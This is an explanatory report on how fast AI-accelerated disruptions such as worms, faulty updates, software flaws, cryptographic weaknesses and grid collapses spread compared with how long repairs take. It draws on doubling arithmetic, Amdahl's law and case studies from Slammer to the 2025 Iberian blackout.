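# Physical and logistical limits on how fast AI-enabled disruptions could spread and recover

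## Why disruptions and repairs run at different speeds

Artificial intelligence could cause large disruptions or speed up those that have other causes. These could include software failures, blackouts, shortages, epidemics and, in the most far-reaching scenarios, a machine-run industry that outgrows the human one. The harm from each would depend on how fast it spreads and how fast people can repair the damage. These two speeds often differ enormously, for a reason that predates AI.

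A computer worm, an infection or a panic spreads from each new victim to others, so it grows faster as it reaches more of them. Most remedies don't spread this way. People have to build a transformer, carry a spare part to where it is needed or sit down in front of a broken machine, and the thousandth repair takes about as long as the first. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus then spreads by itself, while people must manufacture the vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person after another. They expect a more even race in computer security, where attack and defence are both largely digital.

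### Growth by doubling

The *doubling time* is the time a growing quantity takes to double. In *A simplified estimate of the effective reproduction number Rt*, a paper on Italian COVID-19 data, the number of infected people equals the starting number multiplied by 2 raised to the power (time ÷ doubling time). Solving for the time gives a formula that works for anything with a constant doubling time:

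time = doubling time × log₂(final size ÷ starting size)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand and twenty by about a million, so reaching a target a thousand times larger takes only ten more doublings.

If a fault starts in one device and the number of affected devices doubles every 10 seconds, it reaches 10 million devices after 23.3 doublings, or 233 seconds (just under four minutes). Starting in a thousand devices at once would shorten this by only 100 seconds. The doubling time matters much more. At 100 seconds per doubling, the spread from one device to 10 million takes 39 minutes.

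Real growth slows down as targets run out. Early on, almost every device the fault reaches is a healthy one. Later, most of the devices it reaches already have the fault, and the attempt achieves nothing. The simplest description of this is the logistic model, which *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number* gives for the cumulative number of cases C:

dC/dt = rC(1 − C/K)

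Here r is the early growth rate (about 7 percent per second for the fault above) and K is the final size. While C is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As C approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. If the 10 million devices are the only vulnerable ones, the fault reaches half of them after 233 seconds and 99 percent after just under five minutes. In this case the slowdown delays the spread by about a minute.

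The model describes the shape of the curve without explaining it, which is a weakness for forecasting. While growth is still exponential, as in the first minute of an outbreak, the data show how fast the outbreak is spreading (r) but very little about where it will stop (K).

### What recovery time consists of

*Recovery time* runs from the start of a disruption until the service is back at its former level. People who maintain equipment have long divided this period into stages. In the U.S. Coast Guard's *Engineering Logistics CONOP*, downtime consists of the time to discover the failure, isolate the fault and carry out the repair, plus any delay in getting replacement parts. The International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry for *maintenance time* divides the time more finely and includes a separate item for checking that the equipment works afterwards. For buildings hit by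 an earthquake, the California Seismic Safety Commission (2020) also counts the time spent on inspection, financing, engineering advice, competitive bidding and mobilising a contractor before building work starts.

Recovery consists of detection, decision, repair work and the replacement of lost parts. These steps can overlap, since a manager can order parts while an engineer is still diagnosing the fault, but any one of them can delay the whole recovery.

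Suppose each of the 10 million devices needs a technician for 15 minutes, and 50,000 technicians are available. Each technician would have 200 devices to repair, which would take 50 working hours, or more than six eight-hour days. This estimate is optimistic because it leaves out travel time and delays in reaching devices in locked offices. Twice as many technicians would halve the time, but even with one technician at every device, the repair would take 15 minutes, about four times as long as the spread.

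Detection and decision look trivial next to those 50 hours, but they set the size of the job. If somebody stops the fault after three minutes, it has reached about 260,000 devices, and the same technicians can clear them in under an hour and a half. Thirty seconds later there have been three more doublings. Now about 2 million devices are down and the repair takes more than ten hours. (Both figures ignore the logistic slowdown, which would reduce the second one somewhat.)

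Replacing ruined equipment can take longer than any other part of the recovery. Suppose the fault also ruins one device in a hundred beyond repair, and the manufacturer can make 2,000 extra devices a day. Making the 100,000 replacements then takes 50 days. The *bottleneck*, the step or input that limits the speed of the whole process, has moved from the technicians to the factory, so hiring more technicians no longer helps. For equipment that nobody keeps in stock, the relevant figure is the *lead time*, the time from ordering an item to having it ready for use.

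Whether a disruption hurts people depends on *buffers*, the stocks or spare capacity that keep a system running after its supply stops. A hospital with three days of generator fuel can get through a two-day blackout without much trouble, but a four-day blackout would outlast its fuel, even if the cause and the repair crews were the same.

### Which steps more intelligence can speed up

A capable AI could greatly shorten detection and decision, but the total time saved would depend on how long the remaining steps take. Computer designers faced a similar limit in the 1960s, when Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went to "data management housekeeping", which seemed to require doing one step at a time. A specialised machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to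 a third of its size. The housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the ordinary speed, however many processors it had.

Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but the argument became known as Amdahl's law and now has a standard form:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)

Here f is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. However large k gets, the overall speedup never exceeds 1 ÷ (1 − f).

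A 24-month project might take 8 months to plan and 16 to build. If AI makes the planning ten times faster, the project takes 16.8 months. Even instant planning would only shorten it to 16 months, making the whole project 1.5 times as fast as before. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to chip design. If generating designs takes up a fifth of engineers' time and AI does that part 20 times faster, the work as a whole becomes only 1.235 times as fast.

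That paper presents its figures as an illustration, and adds that real workflows are not serial and that AI agents may also speed up specification, debugging and checking. The usual weakness of arguments from Amdahl's law is the value of f, which is an assumption even though the arithmetic is correct. Someone who sets f at a fifth has to show that the other four fifths will stay as slow as they are.

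A classic reply to Amdahl's law is Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which reported results from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. The serial share of his three programs was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, for which Amdahl's formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200. Gustafson's team achieved 1,016 to 1,021 by enlarging the problems. People who get a more powerful computer usually run a more detailed job in the same time instead of repeating the old one, and the serial part hardly grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this to AI agents and argues that when human thought is the serial step, more agents will not finish a given novel task much sooner, but they do let people take on more routine tasks in the same time.

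Amdahl's law usually fits recovery better than Gustafson's because an outage requires a fixed amount of repair work. Gustafson's law is more suited to expansion, where the aim is to do more.

### Two views of the physical steps

Informed people disagree about how much physical and institutional steps would constrain a very capable AI, and some expect these steps to hold it back for a long time. The economist Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), calls them "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarises Jones's argument, puts software at about 2 percent of the US economy, so even free and unlimited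 software would add only about that much to output. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, expect the transformative effects of AI to come "on the timescale of decades".

Physical processes could remain slow even if AI improves quickly. Chan and colleagues think that once AI research is fully automated, software progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if research keeps yielding returns at the estimated rate and no other bottleneck appears. But they also write that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence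 Explosion* (2025) roughly estimates the delays within AI development itself: about three months to train a new leading model, many months to get new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of chips, and years to build new chip factories.

Jones adds that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because improving a chain requires improving nearly every link, while one failed link is enough to break it.

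On the other view, a capable AI finds a faster route or removes the bottleneck. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They accept Amdahl's law and illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would still leave the hour in the shop. But they hold that reasoning can often replace experiments. A better reasoner may find the answer in old data or think of a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can also run many rough tests in parallel, combine several into one and separate the results afterwards, or build faster apparatus. Or it can skip the test and build something that works whichever hypothesis is true.

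Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the scheduled 15. That saving is modest. It matters more that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, with better methods and equipment, after a decade of work on what had been slowing them down. Amdahl conceded something similar in 1967. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would get past the bottlenecks of the day, but that they had got past all the earlier ones.

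Most of the routes that Yudkowsky and Soares list reduce the time needed to learn something. Recovery is often limited by something else, such as a technician's 15 minutes or a factory's daily output, and in those cases the second view holds only if the slow step can be avoided altogether. Sometimes it can. In the device example, instant diagnosis would save little of the 50 hours, but a fix that the devices could download would save nearly all of that time, because the repair would spread by copying, as the fault did. However, a device that can no longer start cannot download anything, as has happened in actual software outages.

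Forethought argues more generally that the slowest step need not set the pace. AI developers will automate the steps with short delays first, and the resulting progress will help shorten the long delays. The slow steps may also contribute little to overall progress. For example, basic materials research takes a very long time to reach the chip factory, but chip design probably matters more. This argument is plausible for a process that can improve in many ways at once. It applies less where every unit has to pass through the slow step, as in the example, where every ruined device has to wait for its replacement.

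Forecasters disagree partly about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, forecasts much faster growth than he does, largely because it predicts earlier automation. But much of the disagreement concerns physical tasks whose difficulty hardly anyone has estimated. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, examines AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a population of superhuman AIs would have technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within "a year or two". It finds it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very fast once they did all the AI research, but says there is no estimate of how hard the technologies themselves are to build. It proposes taking one technology at a time, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they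 run and what machinery they control, and then working out how long they would take to build it.

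## Software failures that spread in minutes and take days to repair

A real worm, Slammer, spread about as fast as the invented fault that doubled every 10 seconds. It began copying itself between computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database software slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from the traffic that reached unused internet addresses. In the first minute the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

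At that rate, the logistic model gives 138 seconds to get from one machine to half of 75,000, and 165 seconds to reach 90 percent. Slammer probably took longer to get from half to 90 percent because it ran short of bandwidth. After about three minutes, it was making more than 55 million attempts per second to reach new machines, and large parts of the internet could not carry any more traffic.

The Slammer worm contained no destructive code, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, also failed. Many sites were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards, but by then it had infected almost every vulnerable machine. The blocking therefore relieved the network without protecting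 the machines. Microsoft had released a software patch that closed the flaw about six months before the outbreak.

On 27 June 2017, the malware NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk. According to Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation*, it spread to ports, offices and ships in more than 120 countries and infected more than 60,000 PCs. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. Deloitte, which had more than 130 people working on the recovery, says that restoring all of Maersk's technology took five weeks. The figures probably differ because the main systems were running after ten days and the rest after five weeks.

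According to Supply Chain Dive, Snabe said the ten-day rebuild would normally have taken at least six months, and that Maersk's volume fell by only 20 percent while it worked essentially without IT. Employees must have kept most of the freight moving by other means, which a more automated company might not be able to do.

The largest of these failures was an accident. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a faulty file that made them crash, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but many ran critical services. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of its Windows sensors (the installed copies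 of its software) were online again by the evening of 24 July, nearly six days after the crash, and about 99 percent by 29 July.

These percentages somewhat overstate the repair because they are shares of all the sensors online before the update, including those on machines that never crashed. If half of the machines had crashed, 97 percent online would mean that 94 percent of the crashed ones were back. But the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so the last missing percent may not have been damage.

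### What sets the speed of spread

A software fault can only reach machines that run the software. Slammer infected roughly 75,000 machines before it ran out of targets, a tiny part of the internet even in 2003, and the faulty CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux computers. But a fault in a small share of machines can cause major disruption if many important organisations use the same product, as airlines and other large companies did with CrowdStrike.

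How fast a worm spreads depends partly on the network. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took about 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected, some 260 times as long as Slammer. According to Moore and colleagues, Code Red was slower because it spent most of its time waiting for responses from other computers, whereas Slammer was often limited only by the capacity of the infected machine's internet connection. Faster connections would therefore have made Slammer spread faster. Code Red probably still infected more machines, over 359,000 in one day, because more were vulnerable to it.

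An automatic update goes directly from one source to every machine that is online and requests it, so it can reach millions of machines without the slow start of an epidemic that grows by doubling. CrowdStrike's bad file spread this way, reaching an average of about 109,000 machines a minute. How far such a file spreads depends mainly on how long it stays available.

Network separation limits how far a failure spreads. Computers that were switched off or disconnected during the 78 minutes never received the file. Maersk's ports were thousands of kilometres apart, but this gave them little protection because they shared a company network. Barriers inside a network can confine a fault to one office or port if administrators have not left convenient ways through them.

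A staged release also limits how far a fault spreads, by delaying most installations. The supplier sends an update to a small group, watches what happens and only then sends it to more. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company already staged new versions of its program, but not the faster type of content that caused the crash. The company promised to stage that content too from then on. If the first group had contained 1 percent of the affected machines and the company had noticed the fault before going further, about 85,000 devices would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

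Staging delays security updates, which have to be quick. CrowdStrike used the faster route so that its customers could respond to new threats at "operational speed", and every hour of staging leaves some customers without the new protection. If attackers exploit newly discovered flaws sooner, the case for immediate updates gets stronger, and the risk of another mistake on the scale of July 2024 rises. Very short stages with automatic monitoring are a reasonable compromise for faults that appear at once, such as a crash on loading, but they would do less against a fault that takes a week to appear.

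### Repair, step by step

Stopping the spread is often the easiest part because a few people can do it remotely. CrowdStrike withdrew one file, and network operators stopped most of Slammer's traffic by changing settings on their own equipment. Neither action repaired the machines already affected. For an outbreak as fast as Slammer, the response must also be automatic to prevent many infections. Moore and colleagues saw "no conceivable way" for administrators to respond to a threat that fast.

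Repairers then have to know which machines to repair. A crashed computer is easy to recognise, but a quiet intrusion may not be. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped after ten minutes, people would have needed hours or days just to identify the attack and would never have found many of the infected machines. A similar problem arose in 2026 with cPanel, a program for managing web servers. webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026) reports that a hosting company had seen attempts to exploit a flaw in the program about 64 days before the public warning in April. The company's chief executive advised anyone who had left access open in that period to treat their systems as possibly compromised, so owners had to investigate machines that might have been healthy.

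Next, the machine has to accept a repair, which may require a person to go to it. The CrowdStrike remedy was simply to start the computer in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and delete one file, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes. The crashed computers could not download a fix, so staff had to do this by hand on each one unless the organisation's administrators could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*.

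Repairing 8.5 million machines at 15 minutes each, the figure assumed in the earlier example, would take about 2.1 million working hours, or five eight-hour days for 53,000 technicians. The real recovery took about as long, but the number of people who worked on it is unknown. Automation gave some help, but CrowdStrike did not introduce it until 22 July, the fourth day, when customers had already repaired many machines by hand.

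Some machines can be repaired without a technician's visit. Administrators can restart a virtual server (a simulated computer inside a data centre) from elsewhere and attach its disk to a healthy machine for repair. Many physical servers have a small separate controller that gives administrators remote access even when the main system is down. Office PCs, airport displays and shop tills often have no such remote access, and if the disk is encrypted, the technician also needs the right recovery key. Buying remote management before a failure may therefore shorten recovery more than any amount of intelligence could afterwards.

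When malware damages the system itself, as it did at Maersk, technicians have to reinstall the system rather than just delete one file. They usually start with the systems that check passwords and permissions, because the others depend on them, then restore servers and databases, and finally applications and users' PCs. Once they have a clean installation image, they can copy it to many PCs at once, so a company can reinstall thousands in a day. Copying doesn't help if the only good backup was connected to the same network and the malware reached it too.

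Restoring data also takes time, however quickly the fault is diagnosed. Moving 100 terabytes takes at least 22 hours over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and more than nine days at 1 gigabit per second. Carrying disks to the site can be quicker. Before reconnecting the restored machines, the owner has to check that the data are complete and that the machines no longer have the original flaw, because a worm still circulating could otherwise reinfect them within minutes.

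AI could help with much of this work by finding the faulty file, writing a repair script, deciding which servers to restore first and testing the result. CrowdStrike, however, found and withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, and most of the remaining days went into reaching and restarting machines. Faster diagnosis would mainly have reduced the number of machines that needed recovery.

### What AI has changed in discovery and patching

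In 2026, the clearest change in software flaws that attackers can use was that they became cheaper to find. In July, researchers at the security company Searchlight Cyber used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find a flaw in WordPress, the program behind hundreds of millions of websites. The search took about ten hours and about $25 of computing. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a site without a password, and the researchers say it was the first of its kind in WordPress's core in almost a decade.

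WordPress released the patch on 17 July. How soon attacks followed depends on what counts as an attack. *Ninety minutes from patch to attack*, by the University of Texas security centre UT Austin RSOC, puts the first one an hour and a half after the patch. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports activity, including probing, within hours, while Searchlight Cyber dates the use of fully developed attacks to less than two days after the release. In the days after disclosure, the security company Patchstack blocked more than 65,000 attempts from over 1,500 addresses, counting only attempts against sites that still had the flaw.

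Slammer appeared about half a year after the patch for the flaw it exploited, so two days is a large change. It is less clear how much of that change AI explains. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Patchstack says a race tends to follow within hours for flaws of this type. The WordPress flaw was also an unusually attractive target, so it is weak evidence about the average flaw. In the cPanel case, attempts to exploit the flaw came two months before it was announced, so faster patching would have come too late for the earliest victims.

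Judging by Patchstack's count, many owners took longer than two days. Protection can also lag for commercial reasons. Wordfence gave paying customers a firewall rule against the WordPress flaw on the day of disclosure and scheduled its release to free users for 16 August, 30 days later. Free users could install the WordPress patch in the meantime, but those who relied on the firewall had to wait a month for protection, while attackers were acting within hours.

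Repairs spread by copying only when the machine or its manager installs them automatically. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every 30 days, 40 million vulnerable machines fall to 20 million in a month and to about 600,000 after half a year. The last machines tend to be the hardest to patch, because nobody maintains them or an old application would stop working with the new version.

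### The PHP2Shell flaws

In October 2026 two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, tested these delays. Researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs stayed unfixed because nobody knew how to exploit them (Whittaker 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*). In early August 2026 the security firm Calif, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, developed a way to take over servers through them. The software had not changed, but better tools had made bugs once judged harmless exploitable. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, calls this technological debt "charged with interest".

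The repair then took about ten weeks. It changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code (Pearlman, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). AI also helped to test the fixes (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Part of the ten weeks was spent getting the fixes to the largest hosting companies before the public release, so that publishing them would expose fewer servers. An AI that wrote the whole repair in a minute would have saved only the programming time. The PHP developers would still have had to check that the new code did not break the websites that depend on it.

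The flaws were meant to stay secret until the patches came out at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but their identification numbers appeared on forums the day before, with a rumoured severity score of 10 out of 10 (the actual score was 9.2). Calif then mistakenly published a video of its own working attack. Amazon's decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and they recorded several more in the early hours of 21 October. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as unsure whether any of these would have worked against a real system.

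On 21 October, many operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, took their sites offline. Popular AI stresses that the downtime was a precaution and not evidence of a break-in. The first widespread disruption therefore came from defensive shutdowns, which began at once, while the attacks were still being developed.

PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone who ran PHP to update immediately. The hosting company DreamHost soon reported that it had updated its whole network, but progress across the internet was much slower. On 22 October, only a day after the release, the scanning company Censys found over 41 million publicly reachable PHP services still running a vulnerable version and roughly 1 million with the fix, according to Greig's *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow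 as experts downplay viability* (2026). This may overstate the exposure, since some Linux distributors add security fixes to an old version without changing its number. But it does show that one company can update the servers it controls faster than millions of separate owners update theirs.

No mass attack came in those first days, though many people had expected one. Standard memory protections made the flaws hard to exploit on real servers, and most of the circulating attack programs worked only in laboratory conditions. By 23 October, dozens of experts had told Greig that no attempt had succeeded, and the security company Sophos had withdrawn its report of a successful attack. The first confirmed successes, against decoys, came within days.

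Attackers also compromised some real systems. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries. On 25 October, the research group Dream, which Tsai quotes, found traces of what appeared to be a Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, some in an environment linked to the US government. These numbers are very small compared with the more than 41 million exposed services, although a few well-chosen government systems can matter more than thousands of abandoned blogs.

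GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) reports that by 28 October the monitoring company had recorded 209,276 attempts against its sensors and two successes, both from the same address. Many of the attempts used programs that could not have worked anywhere, so the figures do not give a success rate for real websites. They show that a count of attempts is a poor measure of danger. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the same gap between confirmed attacks and widespread damage.

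Whittaker credits the early, confidential distribution of patches for the outcome, but he also thinks the internet was lucky that these particular flaws were so hard to exploit. On a more pessimistic reading, attackers had already listed the unpatched servers and lacked only a reliable method, so an easier flaw could have caused a disaster that same week. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't answer that question, because some operators avoided attack by going offline or patching early.

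The emergency continued after the first patches. Another PHP flaw that could let outsiders run code became public on 23 October, two days after those patches came out. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP project was still preparing the update for it on 19 November. Even owners who installed every official update immediately had no complete official fix for nearly four weeks.

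### Replacing cryptography

A flaw in PHP is in a single program, so one project can publish a fix. But cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is built into browsers, bank cards, phones, cars and factory controllers. Replacing it is among the slowest repairs in computing, and became more urgent in December 2026.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies informed the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both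 companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Three days earlier the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, but saw no immediate threat. The secrecy delays attackers, but it makes planning harder for everyone else. For example, an owner with a million devices would like to replace the weakest ones first but does not know which they are.

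The new standards may eventually need replacing too. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards, including a new attack on certain related problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack did not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It therefore makes sense to switch now and to build devices whose cryptography their owners can change again.

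An ordinary update can deliver much of the switch to a new cryptographic method for a website or phone app. But both ends of a connection have to support the new method, so an operator usually keeps the old one running until the last important customer or supplier has changed. Before switching, an organisation also has to find where it uses cryptography. Large organisations often do not know every place, because much of it is inside products they bought from someone else.

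Devices in the field are harder to upgrade. Some have too little memory or computing power for the larger keys and signatures of the post-quantum standards. Others have part of their cryptography fixed in a chip, so the owner must replace the chip or the whole device. Equipment in hospitals, vehicles or power stations may need new safety approval after a change, and a factory may be able to stop its machines only during planned maintenance. If a utility has a million meters that each need a visit, and 200 technicians can each make ten visits a day, the work takes 500 working days, or about two years, not counting the lead time for new parts.

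A device that accepts remote updates can be repaired without a visit, but only while its cryptography still works. The device normally checks a digital signature to confirm that an update comes from the manufacturer. Once attackers can forge that signature, they can send their own updates, and the manufacturer can no longer rely on remote updates to deliver the repair. Owners therefore have to change the signature system before anyone breaks it. Message encryption also has to be replaced before it is broken, because an eavesdropper who recorded messages years ago will then be able to read them, and no later update can make them secret again.

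## How power grids collapse and how they are restored

Almost every repair described so far needs electricity, and a power grid can collapse faster than the Slammer worm spread. The grid itself stores very little energy, so the power flowing into it must always match what customers use plus the losses in the wires. Batteries and reservoirs hold some energy, but it helps only while the equipment that delivers it is running.

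### Why operators cannot react in time

Most large power stations generate electricity with heavy rotors, and all the rotors on a grid spin in step. In Europe, their speed produces an alternating current of 50 cycles per second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If one station fails, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the rotors at the other stations, which slow down and lower the frequency.

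The speed of the fall depends on the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply the grid's full capacity:

initial fall in frequency = normal frequency × power deficit ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

The deficit is a share of the system's capacity. The factor of 2 appears because a rotor's energy rises with the square of its speed, so losing 1 percent of the speed releases about 2 percent of the energy.

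If a 50 Hz grid with an inertia constant of 4 seconds suddenly loses a tenth of its supply, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 0.1 ÷ 8, or about 0.6 Hz per second. At that rate it would reach 48 Hz in 3.2 seconds. In practice the fall slows down, because other stations raise their output and some motors draw less power as they turn more slowly. But even with twice the inertia, the same fall would take only 6.4 seconds, barely enough time for a control room operator to read the first alarm.

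Grid operators therefore leave the first response to relays, automatic devices that open a switch when a measurement crosses a set limit. Some relays cut off blocks of customers when the frequency drops too far, which is called *load shedding*. In the example, shedding a tenth of the demand would bring the grid back into balance but cause a partial blackout. Other relays disconnect individual generators and lines to protect them from damage. This can make the shortage worse, because each generator that disconnects takes its output off a grid that is already short of power.

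### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Relays of both types acted on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 Spanish time. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member official panel the following March. The panel described a chain of weaknesses, rather than a single cause, that ended in a collapse caused by excessive voltage, the first of its kind in Europe.

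To keep voltage stable, grid operators must also balance reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Long, lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb it, which lowers the voltage.

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth on the grid. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's 472-page report, explains that Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also raised the voltage in Spain and Portugal.

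The voltage climbed quickly from 12:32:00. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 megawatts (MW) of generation. Another 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces within the next two seconds. Including smaller losses earlier in that minute, Spain had by then lost about 2,500 MW. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect.

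Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the panel's two leaders, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected, and at 12:33:24 the last link failed and the whole system was down. The collapse took 27 seconds from the event near Granada, and under a minute and a half from the start of the rapid rise in voltage.

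Load shedding started as designed but did not help. Engineers had planned it for a shortage of power, the case that the frequency formula describes, but overvoltage had already done the damage by the time the frequency fell. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that load shedding can sometimes make overvoltage worse, because cutting off customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

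UKERC, a British energy research centre, considers weak voltage control the key failure in the Iberian blackout. Spanish rules had renewable plants absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The plants could have helped to hold the voltage down, but nobody required them to. The Spanish grid operator had noticed the problem and was waiting for the regulator to approve a new rule. Many commentators blamed a lack of inertia, since solar panels have no rotors. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the panel tested this and found that the Iberian grid would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia.

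Conventional power stations were supposed to control the voltage, but several absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Spain also let the voltage on its main lines rise to 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that level, which left hardly any margin. Some had set their relays to disconnect at even lower voltages.

Some equipment that could have helped was not in use. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides from the panel's press briefing, shows that only about 58 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32. Operators had disconnected other reactors during the swings, when the voltage was low, and there was not enough time to reconnect them by hand. The panel recommends automatic switching. An AI system in the control room could have done this, but so could a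 simple, existing type of controller.

EPRI puts more weight on how the grid was run that morning. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected the voltage and notes that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled than on any earlier day of 2025. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in who is blamed, paid for its review. Still, the two accounts are compatible, and both support faster and more automatic voltage control.

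### Fifteen hours to restore the transmission grid

The restoration took about 2,000 times as long as the 27-second collapse. The times below come from ENTSO-E's preliminary chronology (2025), except the last, which comes from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025).

| Spanish time | Since the collapse | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | 11 minutes | First line from France is live again |
| 13:04 | 31 minutes | Link to Morocco is live again |
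| By about 13:30 | Under 1 hour | Several Spanish hydroelectric plants begin to start up without the grid |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | 3 h 38 min and 4 h 53 min | Portugal's two black-start plants succeed after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | 6 h 3 min | First line between Spain and Portugal is live again |
| 00:22 | 11 h 49 min | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| About 04:00 | 15 h 27 min | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
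| 07:00 | 18 h 27 min | 99.95 percent of Spanish demand is back |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that Spain first drew power from the working grids of France and Morocco and added its own plants later. Spain, Portugal's only neighbour, had also lost power, so Portugal had to begin with a *black start*, which means restarting a grid without outside power. It took nearly four hours to get one plant working from which the rest of the grid could be restored.

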